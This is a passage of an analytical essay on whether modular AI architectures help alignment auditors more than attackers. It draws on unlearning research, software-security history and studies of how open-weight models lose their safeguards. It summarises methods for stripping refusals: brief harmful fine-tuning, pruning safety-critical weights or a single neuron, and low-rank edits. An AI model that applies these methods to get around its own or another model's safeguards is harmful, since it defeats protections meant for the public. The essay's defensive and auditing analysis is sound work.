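# Does a modular architecture help those who audit an AI model's alignment more than those who attack it?

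## The question, the terms and how an answer can be scored

Modularity is the degree to which a system's functions sit in separate parts with few connections between them. Most of the neural networks behind current AI systems have little modularity built in. Training spreads what they learn across the whole network, and their builders cannot locate a given piece of knowledge or a given habit. Some researchers want to change this, partly so that people can check what they have built. An auditor is anyone who inspects a model, inside or out, to learn what it knows, what it aims at and whether its safeguards work. This job would be much easier if each of these things were in a known part of the network.

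A part of a model that is easy to find and check is also easy to remove. A safeguard is anything in or around a model that prevents harmful use, and an attacker is someone who wants the model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Knowing where a safeguard is located is as useful to an attacker as to an auditor. If a model keeps its refusals in one small block, the auditor can test that block, and the attacker can delete it. Removing or switching off part of a network while keeping the rest is called excision. Whether modular structure helps auditors more than attackers therefore depends on what the part contains, who can access it, and how hard the attack would be without that structure.

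### How a network stores what it learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The research organisation RAND (2024) estimates that three English words make about four tokens on average. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers, each made of many simple units called neurons. The strength of a connection between two neurons is called a weight. The model's parameters are its weights and a few other learned numbers. Parameters stay fixed while the model is in use, but the values the neurons produce, called activations, change with every input.

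Training sets the parameters. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm measures the error and calculates the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly. The algorithm then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining, the first and largest stage, as weeks or months of this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller and more specific dataset, at a small fraction of the cost. Developers use it to make a model useful and teach it to refuse some requests, while attackers use it to remove those refusals.

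In a dense model, all parameters take part in processing every token. Nothing in the procedure gives each concept its own place, and there is reason to expect concepts to share space. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a very small network to store five features in only two dimensions. A feature is some property of the input, such as the presence of the colour red. When the features occurred often, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rarer, at 80% sparsity, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm because rare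 features seldom occur together.

Superposition is the storing of more concepts than a network has neurons. A large network can store far more, because although a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. As a result, single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Deleting that neuron may impair the network's handling of all four. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy-model result carries over to real networks.

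Attackers can remove a dense model's safeguards by fine-tuning, even if superposition prevents anyone from finding them and cutting them out. Fine-tuning uses the gradient to adjust the relevant weights, wherever they are, without the attacker ever learning which ones they are. Superposition therefore hinders auditors much more than attackers, because auditors need to understand the network, while attackers only need to change it.

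The most common departure from the dense design is the mixture of experts, or MoE. Its layers hold many sub-networks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and picks a few. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, with x as the input to the layer and y as its output:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from x, and gᵢ(x) is the weight that expert's output receives, based on the router's scores. An unselected expert has a gᵢ of zero and requires no computation, which is the main reason developers use the design. Routing sparsity is the number of active experts divided by the total number of experts, so a lower figure means sparser routing. It is 0.25 for Mixtral-8x7B and about 0.06 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Although the experts are separate parts of the network, they may not perform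 separate functions.

### Suppressing knowledge and removing it

The standard safeguard inside a model is refusal training, which fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that this restricts what the model outputs but leaves the underlying capability intact. Two other approaches target the capability itself.

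Unlearning removes a piece of knowledge from a trained model. The usual baseline method is RMU, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced. RMU fine-tunes a few adjacent layers so that hazardous text pushes their activations towards one fixed random direction, at a size that later layers can no longer use. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the activations on harmless text, to preserve the model's other abilities.

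Data filtering leaves unwanted material out of the training data, so there is nothing to unlearn. In their survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain can give durable protection, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity, or for niche scientific topics, does not. Filtering is also expensive for a developer who wants several versions of a model that each omit different material, because each version needs its own training run.

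Judging any of this requires a test of what the model still knows. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it, because publishing questions on the dangerous material itself would help attackers. RMU lowered the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

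A score near 25% counts as success only if the knowledge is gone, and the model may know more than its answers reveal. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did little better than chance. Roland and colleagues use a harsher test, in which they fine-tune the model on 512 passages from the forbidden subject, about half a million tokens, and measure again. If the ability comes straight back, the method had suppressed it without removing it. They acknowledge that this is a limited adversary. With enough data and computing power, even a model that never saw the subject will learn some of it.

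### What "modular" can mean

The usual measure of modularity comes from graph theory and compares the number of connections inside a network's parts with the number expected by chance. It measures wiring, which is only a rough guide to function (two strong connections can cancel each other out, for instance). When people call a network modular, they usually mean something more useful, and they tend to conflate three properties that don't always occur together.

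A part is *readable* if an inspector can work out what it does. It is *removable* if someone can cut it out and the rest of the network still works. It is *complete* if it holds all of a function, with no second copy or remnant elsewhere.

An auditor needs each part to be readable and complete, meaning that it contains everything that affects the behaviour it handles. Suppose the part that handles refusals is readable, but a second mechanism elsewhere also affects them. The auditor inspects the part, finds it sound, and approves the model without examining the second mechanism. That may be worse than a dense model, where auditors don't assume they have seen everything.

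An attacker who wants to strip out a safeguard needs the part that holds it to be removable and mostly complete, but not readable. If a model has a hundred parts and one of them holds the safeguard, the attacker can find it with a hundred short tests, switching off each part in turn and checking whether the model still refuses. An auditor can run the same tests, but they show which part matters only for the requests tested, and an audit is largely about requests that nobody thought to test. For this reason, structure that is removable but not readable is the worst kind to have. If the part is incomplete, the safeguard is partly protected, because whatever lies elsewhere in the model remains after the part is removed.

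All this assumes that the part holds a safeguard. If it holds hazardous knowledge instead, the developer is the one who wants to remove it, and the attacker hopes the removal was incomplete. Roland and colleagues suggest deleting such parts before publishing a model's weights. An attacker would then have to put the knowledge back, which is a different and probably harder task than removing a safeguard. They caution that some capabilities overlap so heavily with wanted ones that perhaps no method can separate them cleanly.

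A part might also hold a goal, meaning whatever in the parameters steers the model's choices towards some outcome across many tasks. Goals matter most for alignment, which is a model's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions. They are also the hardest to test. Multiple-choice questions can measure a model's knowledge of virology, but a model can answer questions about its aims in whatever way its training rewarded. An auditor who could find and read the part that holds a goal would learn something that questioning can't reliably reveal, though an attacker who found the same part might replace it.

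### Who can reach the parts

An *outside user* sends prompts and reads answers through a chat window or a programming interface. They cannot see or remove any part of the model, so its internal structure makes little direct difference to them.

A *downloader* has the published weights of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. The downloader can easily turn off any filters that ran outside the model and can use both fine-tuning and excision, and nobody is monitoring. But the downloader has only what the developer chose to publish.

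A *thief* has the full weights of a model, including any part that the developer meant to withhold. According to RAND, someone who has stolen weights needs only computing power and the architecture to abuse the model freely. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024, and said it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights. The difference between a thief and a downloader hardly matters for a dense model with one set of weights, but it matters a lot for a modular one, because a thief who takes the original gets the virology part even if the developer deleted it from the published copy.

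An *insider* works for the developer and also knows how the model was made, which part does what, and which data went where. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* observes that this kind of knowledge can't be protected by locking up a single file, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Modularity plausibly makes this worse, since an insider could give away the location of a behaviour in one sentence, such as "the refusals are in block four". Some insiders can also alter the model before any auditor sees it.

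Auditors, like attackers, can have different levels of access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (queries only), white-box access (weights, activations and gradients) and outside-the-box access (training data, code, documentation and internal findings). Reading a part requires white-box access, so an auditor who can only send queries gains almost nothing from a modular design. Giving auditors more access would help, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that overly broad access can let bad actors exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Any claim that modularity favours one side should therefore state the access that both sides have, because the design can easily look good if the auditor has the weights and the attacker can only send queries.

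### Putting a price on both sides

It would be simpler to ask whether a safeguard can be removed, yes or no. For anyone who holds the weights the answer is always yes, given enough fine-tuning, as Casper and colleagues note in their survey of open-weight models, and all that a developer can do is make the removal onerous. So the useful quantity is cost, in money, hours or computing power:

auditor's ratio = cost of an audit on the dense model ÷ cost of the same audit on the modular model

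attacker's ratio = cost of an attack on the dense model ÷ cost of the same attack on the modular model

A ratio above 1 means that the job took less work on the modular model, and a ratio below 1 means that it took more. The two models should be equally capable, and the results have to meet the same standard. The auditor has to reach the same confidence in each case, and the attacker has to end up with an equally compliant model that is still as good at everything else. The compute ratio of Roland and colleagues is a precedent for this kind of score. It converts a model's error on a subject, a figure that means little to most people, into an amount of work. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same error, and report how far through training that was. A compute ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model is as good at virology as the ordinary one was after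 60% of its training.

Every number in the following table is invented, and serves only to show how the score behaves. Costs are in dollars.

| Invented case | Audit, dense → modular | Auditor's ratio | Attack, dense → modular | Attacker's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in one part; dense version easy to strip | 500,000 → 50,000 | 10 | 200 → 2 | 100 |
| Safeguard in one part; dense version hard to strip | 500,000 → 50,000 | 10 | 2,000,000 → 20,000 | 100 |
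| Hazardous knowledge in one part, deleted before release | 500,000 → 50,000 | 10 | 200 → 20,000 | 0.01 |

In both safeguard cases, modularity cuts the attacker's cost by a factor ten times larger than the auditor's. But it adds only those attackers who can afford to attack the modular model and could not afford to attack the dense one. When the dense model's safeguards are easy to strip, these are people with between 2 and 200 dollars to spend, and few of them are likely to be serious attackers. The attacker then saves only 198 dollars from a hundredfold reduction, while the auditor saves 450,000 dollars from a tenfold one, which could let a developer commission an audit for every release instead of only once.

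When the dense model is hard to strip, the same ratio of 100 means that the cost of an attack falls from two million dollars to twenty thousand, which many more criminal groups can afford. When knowledge has been deleted, the cost rises instead, and attackers with a few hundred dollars can no longer afford one.

The attacker's ratio therefore means little without the starting price, and there is good evidence that this price is low for open-weight dense models. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues uses the term "marginal risk" for how much a release adds to the risk that existing models already pose. An attacker who finds one model hard to strip can pick another, so if a dense model of similar ability is freely available and costs 200 dollars to strip, making a second model strippable for 2 dollars adds very little risk.

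For some questions, especially those about goals, there may be no method that gives an auditor a confident answer on a dense model, however much effort they spend. The auditor's score then can't be computed as a ratio, and we can only report whether the modular structure made an audit possible. The effort a modular audit takes is also easy to underestimate. It includes showing that the part is complete, which means searching the rest of the network for anything relevant that the part doesn't hold. That search could take nearly as much work as auditing a dense model.

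## Software security: small isolated guards and scattered tamper checks

Programmers were debating modular structure decades before anyone trained a large language model, and those who defend software against attackers have arrived at two opposite practices. Engineers who build secure operating systems face attackers who can't edit the program, so they put the security code in one small place and isolate it. Engineers who protect commercial software from its own users face attackers who can edit the program, so they scatter the security code throughout it and tangle it with everything else.

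### Hiding a decision inside a module

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how a programmer should divide a program into parts. His example was a small program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order. The line "small isolated guards" would also appear as "isolated guards small" and "guards small isolated", so a reader could look it up under any of its words.

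Most programmers would give each step its own module: one for input, one for shifting, one for sorting, one for output, and a fifth to run them in order. Parnas objected that these modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so each one depends on how the tables are laid out. If a programmer later packs the characters differently, every module may have to change. In his alternative, a single module stores the lines, and the others access them only through a few functions, such as one that returns a given character of a given word. No other module contains information about the storage format, so changing the format requires changing only one module. Parnas called this information hiding. Each module hides one design decision, preferably one that is difficult or likely to change.

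The same choice affects anyone who has to inspect the program. To understand the output module in the first version, a reader needs to know something about the input, shifting and sorting modules, and Parnas thought such a system made sense only as a whole. He thought a reader could understand the second version one module at a time, though he called this his subjective judgment and offered no measurement. Both versions have separate parts with defined interfaces, so dividing a system into parts is not enough to help an inspector. Each part must also depend on very few details of the others.

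Parnas also noted that the two versions could be identical once assembled into runnable code. The structure is in the source code that people read and change, and may be missing from the code that runs. A software company can therefore show its auditors a clearly structured program and sell its customers a version whose structure is hard to see. With a neural network, however, the auditor inspects the same weights that run, so anyone who downloads them also gets any structure the auditor could use. The developer can withhold its notes on what each part does, but a downloader can recover much of that information by switching parts off and watching what changes.

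### The case for one small guard

Each time a program tries to read a file or use a device, the operating system has to decide whether to allow it. Security engineers call the component that makes these decisions a reference monitor. They require that it check every access, that the programs it controls be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough for people to verify completely.

The reasoning behind the third requirement appears in a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first of its eight design principles is economy of mechanism, which means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. The principle applies to any software, but they thought protection needed it more than most. An error that leaves an unwanted way into a system doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try to get in that way. Nobody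 will notice it before an attacker does unless someone reads the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens the audit, because an auditor who suspects that a privilege was misused needs to check only the few programs that hold it.

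Under a third principle from Saltzer and Schroeder, open design, a protection mechanism should depend on a small secret that is easier to protect, such as a key or a password, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the mechanism works. Any number of reviewers can then study the mechanism without weakening it. If all safeguards worked this way, developers could publish a full map of each one without helping attackers. But a refusal that a model learned in training has no key, so someone who can edit the weights and knows where the refusal is needs nothing else to remove it.

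Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed rating a mechanism by the effort needed to defeat it, which they called the work factor. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be adequate if an attacker has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can get through them all in under half a second. The effort needed to defeat the same mechanism therefore depends on the attacker's access. They warned that the work factor can't be calculated for many mechanisms. Where systematic guessing can't work, an attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take.

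### A guard small enough to prove correct

The kernel of an operating system is the part that runs in the processor's most privileged mode. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw anywhere in it can undermine everything on the machine. In a monolithic system such as Linux or Windows, most services run inside the kernel, including file storage, networking and device drivers. The Linux kernel had about 26 million lines of source code by 2018. A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privilege and runs the other services outside the kernel, as ordinary programs called servers.

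seL4 is a microkernel with 8,700 lines of code in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the C code always behaves as a formal specification prescribes, and a computer checked the proof. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one defines what each operation does, a second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code itself. They showed that the second description allows everything the C code can do, and that the first allows everything in the second. It follows that the kernel never crashes and never gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no malformed or malicious request from a program can subvert it.

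In the proof, a user program may do anything to the parts of the machine it can reach. The result therefore covers hostile programs without anyone having to anticipate the attacks, which no audit based on test cases can do.

The proof by Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware, cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later extended the proof to the compiled binary code and to the kernel's enforcement of access rights. The original team conceded that the specification could also be wrong, in which case the kernel would reproduce the mistake. This risk is manageable for a kernel, because the specification is a third the size of the code and uses simpler concepts. It would be much more serious for a language model, because nobody has a comparable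 specification of what a harmful request is.

Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which nine went into general tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second kernel of this kind to take six. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest, and the proof revealed another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing errors, but many of these could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

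One operation later added to the kernel had little to do with the rest of it, and took a day to design and program and less than a week to verify. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions that many other parts relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. The effort of checking a change depended more on how many connections it touched than on its size. An auditor who hopes to save effort on a modular neural network should probably expect the same, and count the connections between parts as well as the parts.

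### How many real attacks would isolation have stopped?

Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) tried to quantify the benefit in *The Jury Is In*. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated as critical in late 2017, meaning 9 or more out of 10 on the standard severity scale. They imagined an operating system that does everything Linux does but runs on seL4, hosting a bug-free application that needs the network, stored files and the display. For each flaw, they assessed what an attacker could still do to that application. Two of them scored every flaw independently, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three flaws that had too little information to judge, which left 112.

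| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the threat to the application | 33 | 29% |
| Removes it only if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Leaves the attacker able only to stop a particular service | 19 | 17% |
| Confines the damage, but some data can still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Makes no difference | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless accessories, which mishandled data arriving over the network. In Linux the driver is part of the kernel, so an attacker could crash the machine and possibly run any code with full privileges. On a microkernel the driver would be a separate program, and an attacker who took it over could exchange messages with the Wi-Fi server and do little else.

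Biggs and colleagues emphasise that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. That figure includes the largest group, 43 cases in which the attacker could still read or alter something belonging to the application. The structure and the proof together would eliminate 40% of the flaws entirely.

Even the 40% calls for some caution, because nobody had built the system and every score is a judgment about a hypothetical design. The imagined application is designed to rely as little as possible on the services around it, for example by encrypting what it sends, and most existing applications are not. The study also holds the set of flaws fixed, whereas a real replacement for Linux would have flaws of its own, in the servers and in the messages between them. One file-system flaw is classed as only a loss of service in the paper's text but as something worse in the full list of scores. The paper's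 own estimate of the statistical uncertainty is about nine percentage points, and Heiser, one of its authors, helped create seL4. Still, an error would have to be very large to reverse the direction of the result. In terms of the two ratios, isolation made the audit easier and the attack harder, which is the best outcome for a developer.

One of the five flaws that isolation would not have affected was in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a connection it shared with other hardware, and an attacker could use that connection to replace the software that starts the phone. The attacker's code would then run before the kernel. A verified kernel would not help, because the proof applies only to a kernel that starts unaltered on hardware that works as expected. The protection against editing a guard therefore has to be in place before the guard starts.

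### When the user controls the machine

Companies that sell software deliver it to machines they don't control, and some buyers will want to remove the part that checks whether they have paid. Chang and Atallah (2001), in *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, write that companies at the time usually protected a program with a single security module loosely attached to the rest. They consider this weak however elaborate the module is, because all its work has to end in a decision about whether the program may run. If that decision happens in one place, a person who can edit the program only has to find and change that place.

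A reference monitor also makes its decisions in one place. It can do this safely because the processor's privilege modes prevent ordinary programs from writing to the kernel's memory. On a customer's own computer, the customer controls the processor and everything that runs on it, so nothing outside the security module protects it from change.

Chang and Atallah proposed protecting a program with many small guards. One kind computes a checksum, a number that changes if the code it covers changes, and compares it with the correct value. If the two differ, the guard can, for example, quietly record the mismatch or make the program crash some time later, when the cause is hard to trace. Another kind overwrites altered code with a clean copy before the program uses it. The guards also protect each other. If they form a ring in which each protects the next, an attacker has to disable all of them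 at the same time. If every guard is connected to every other through some chain, the attacker's work should grow in proportion to the number of guards.

Their software automatically installed 25 guards in a file-compression program, 70 in a program that translates machine code into readable form, and 144 in a video converter, without making any of the files larger. The programs slowed down by less than 5% when each guard ran only once, and by at most 32% when guards ran every time the program reached them.

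These experiments measured the overhead that guards create for the defender. Chang and Atallah reported no trial in which skilled people tried to defeat a guarded program, so their claim that protecting takes little effort and attacking takes a lot rests on argument and experience. They also had a commercial interest, since Purdue University had applied for a patent and licensed the technology to Arxan, a company with which both were affiliated. They acknowledged that a determined attacker could eventually study the program closely enough to rewrite it from scratch. They aimed to "raise the bar" long enough for a company to sell most of its copies first.

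Scattering makes a program harder for anyone to read, and Chang and Atallah wanted the guards to blend in with the surrounding code. Auditors avoid this difficulty because the software inserts the guards after the program is compiled. The programmers and their auditors keep the clean source code, and only the customer's copy contains the guards. This kind of protection depends on the two forms that Parnas noticed, so it isn't available for a model whose auditors and attackers work on the same weights.

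The main alternative at the time was hardware. A secure coprocessor can run a program in encrypted form, so its code never appears in memory the user can read, and a smart card can do this for small fragments. In both cases, something outside the guard stops the user from editing it. Chang and Atallah accepted that such hardware resists tampering but doubted that it was worth the cost in ordinary homes.

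### Anderson's argument that openness is neutral

The two practices differ in who can edit the program, but an older argument is about who can read it. Supporters of open-source software say that publishing the code helps users find and fix flaws, and opponents reply that it also helps attackers find them. In 2002 the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that the two effects cancel out exactly under idealised conditions. He meant the argument to cover anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find, which would include a modular design.

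He started from a model of how software becomes more reliable as people test it. Each bug has its own rate Eᵢ of showing up, and the chance that it is still undiscovered after t random tests is

e^(−Eᵢt)

Testers find common bugs quickly, and rare ones linger. For any single bug this chance falls off fast, but a large program always has rarer bugs that testing has hardly begun to reach. Under the model's assumptions, their combined effect is that the chance of a failure on the next test falls only in proportion to the testing already done:

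chance of failure ≈ K/t

K depends on the initial quality of the code. A system that should run for 10,000 hours between failures therefore needs about 10,000 hours of testing, which is close to what engineers observe.

Suppose that withholding the source code makes bugs λ times harder to find. If the defenders tested with the source code and only the attackers lack it, the attackers' chance of success per test falls to K/(λt), and secrecy has helped. But if the defenders also tested without the source code, their t hours of testing were equivalent to only t/λ hours with it, so the attackers' chance is K/(λ × t/λ), which is K/t again.

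Suppose that withholding the source code makes flaws take five times as long to find (λ = 5). In 10,000 hours of testing, the defenders of a closed system then find only what they would have found in 2,000 hours with the code. After that testing, an attacker who had the code could expect to find a flaw in about 2,000 hours. An attacker without it needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, the same as if everyone had had the code from the start.

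Anderson set out the conditions more plainly in a later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*. There must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, and the bugs must be independent and similarly distributed. Testers must come across them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it is found. He didn't believe that real systems meet these conditions. He compared his result to an economics theorem that every well-behaved auction raises the same amount of money on average. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and the theorem is useful because it shows which departures from the ideal to look for.

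Some of the departures favour attackers, because an attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find the particular flaw that the attacker will use. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which shows up once in a billion hours on average. An attacker can expect to find one in about a thousand hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about a thousand, and so has roughly a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker found.

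Slow repairs also help attackers. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. His own team once gave a company nine months to fix a flaw before publishing it, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Anderson also thought that related bugs can make a system brittle. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology no longer gave much protection. Its obscurity had mainly kept away people who might have found the flaws earlier. Hostile testers are also much better at finding flaws than evaluators the company pays, which is a reason to want outside auditors.

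Openness can also help defenders. Programmers may write more carefully when they know others will read their code, which would lower K, and users of open systems may be more willing and able to report problems.

Anderson's argument gives a default for modular neural networks that depends on who can see inside the model. Suppose modularity makes flaws in a safeguard m times easier to find for anyone with that access. If auditors and attackers both have it, neither side gains under Anderson's assumptions. If only auditors have it, t hours of their work achieve what mt hours would without modularity, while attackers search as slowly as before, so the chance of a successful attack falls to K/(mt).

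However, Anderson's model covers only flaws that defenders can fix once they find them. A downloader doesn't need a flaw to delete a safeguard, so an auditor who confirms that the safeguard works perfectly has done nothing to prevent its removal.

### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model is protected much like the microkernel. It runs on its developer's servers, and an outside user can only send it text. The server's operating system and access controls keep the user away from the weights, so the developer can make a safeguard inside the model as isolated and readable as they like without making it easier for that user to remove.

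The server meets only one of the three requirements for a reference monitor, tamper resistance. The model must still route every harmful request through the safeguard, and someone must be able to verify that the safeguard works. Verification currently falls far short of the standard set by seL4, where the proof covers every possible input. A trained safeguard has to judge text written to mislead it, and a user who finds wording it handles badly can get past it without editing anything.

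The safeguard is also only as secure as the server that holds the model. Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have a limited way to change its weights. A thief who copies the weights is no longer bound by the access controls, and the safeguard is easier to remove because it is all in one place. A developer that relies on an isolated safeguard therefore has a stronger reason to prevent theft than one whose safeguards would be easy to remove anyway.

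Users can tamper with a downloaded model, just as they can with commercial software on their own computers, and in some respects the model is harder to protect. A guard in a program can check the code around it while the program runs, whereas running a neural network normally doesn't include checking the weights against a record of their intended values. A developer could add such a check to the software that runs the network, but downloaders can use other software.

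A software company may also need protection for only a few months of sales, and it can arrange the guards differently in each copy so that an attack on one doesn't work on the next. Published weights are normally identical for everyone and stay in circulation indefinitely. Once one capable person has stripped the safeguards and published the result, anyone else can download it.

Scattering a safeguard through a model's weights would protect the model less than guards protect a program. Chang and Atallah's method, if it works, does so because an attacker has to find the guards before disabling them. An attacker can fine-tune a model without finding the safeguard, so scattering only prevents them from cutting it out. Scattering would help more if someone found a way to make fine-tuning difficult.

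That leaves the developer of a downloadable model with two options from the software literature. One is to let the weights run only inside secure hardware, which would make the model a hosted one in every respect except where it runs. The other is to apply least privilege to the model's knowledge and leave the hazardous parts out of the published copy, as Roland and colleagues propose. Downloaders then can't misuse those parts, and the developer no longer has to guard them on other people's machines.

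## Ordinary dense models: how long safeguards last once the weights are public

How much an attacker gains from modularity depends on how hard dense models already are to attack. Researchers have measured that difficulty many times. Ordinary refusals fail after a few steps of fine-tuning, and methods for strengthening refusals have mostly done worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own.

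### Why refusals are shallow

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models, the pretrained versions that have had no safety training. On 330 harmful requests, the two versions differed mainly in how they chose the first few tokens of an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base model start with a short refusal phrase, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help, so safety training only had to make that opening likely.

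"Shallow" here refers to position in the answer, not to layers of the network. Qi and colleagues trace this shallowness to how developers train refusals. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then stops. In the next stage, developers reward or penalise the model's own answers. A model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

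Very little fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens of its answers changed most.

Developers can train models to refuse even after an answer has begun badly. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, and it resisted several attacks better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard one, including well past the opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal states distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer, which developers could build on. All this should help against outside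 users. Qi and colleagues also devised a form of fine-tuning that preserves refusals by holding the first tokens steady, but it works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, which a downloader won't do.

### Localised without being a module

Attackers can also remove refusals from a dense model without retraining it. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) found that about 3% of the weights in Llama 2 chat models matter for safety but not for other abilities. Removing those weights destroyed the safeguards while the models stayed useful. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) later found that one neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards in each of seven models from two families.

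These figures measure how little an attacker has to change, not how much of the network the safeguard occupies. Cutting one wire can silence a burglar alarm, but inspecting that wire reveals almost nothing about when the alarm would ring. Similarly, an auditor who finds the neuron learns little about when the safeguard would activate.

The 2024 study also gave its result in another unit, and by that measure safety depended on 2.5% of the model's *ranks*. A layer stores many of its weights in matrices, and a matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. Suppose someone changes W by adding the product of two thin matrices:

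new output = Wx + BAx

If A has r rows and B has r columns, then BAx is a mixture of the same r directions whatever the input x is. We call r the rank of the change, though strictly it is the maximum rank. A 2,000-by-2,000 matrix has four million weights. A rank-2 change to it takes only 8,000 numbers to write down, yet it can alter every weight. Someone looking for the part of the network that had changed would find small changes nearly everywhere.

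Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, used such changes to disable single abilities in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. For each ability, they trained a low-rank change that made the model as likely to prefer a wrong answer as the right one, while penalizing any effect on ordinary text. Rank 2 worked for all five abilities they compared, including translation and moral reasoning. Accuracy on the targeted ability fell by 20 to 43 percentage points, while the average score across 24 other tasks, initially 0.50, never fell below 0.47. Higher ranks generally did no better.

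The low-rank change was compared with adding noise to the ten components that each of several standard methods rated most important. On one grammatical task, adding noise to the components chosen by causal tracing cut accuracy by 38 points, close to the 43 points of the low-rank change. But the average score on other tasks fell to 0.04, because those tasks also relied on the same components.

So a function can be localised without being a module. It can depend on a few directions in each of many layers, with no neuron or block dedicated to it. Fu and colleagues caution that the two-dimensional subspace they find may not be unique or minimal. Another subspace might work equally well, so finding one doesn't show an auditor the whole mechanism. A model that has become equally likely to give right and wrong answers may also still contain the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

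Dense models therefore already seem to have the worst kind of structure, which lets attackers remove safeguards but doesn't let auditors read them. A developer who avoids modular designs to keep safeguards hidden gives up the benefit to auditors and hides very little.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The best-known attempt to make safeguards last is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first apply an unlearning method similar to RMU. Then they simulate attacks during training. In each round the program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps as an attacker would, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. With θ for the weights, training minimises

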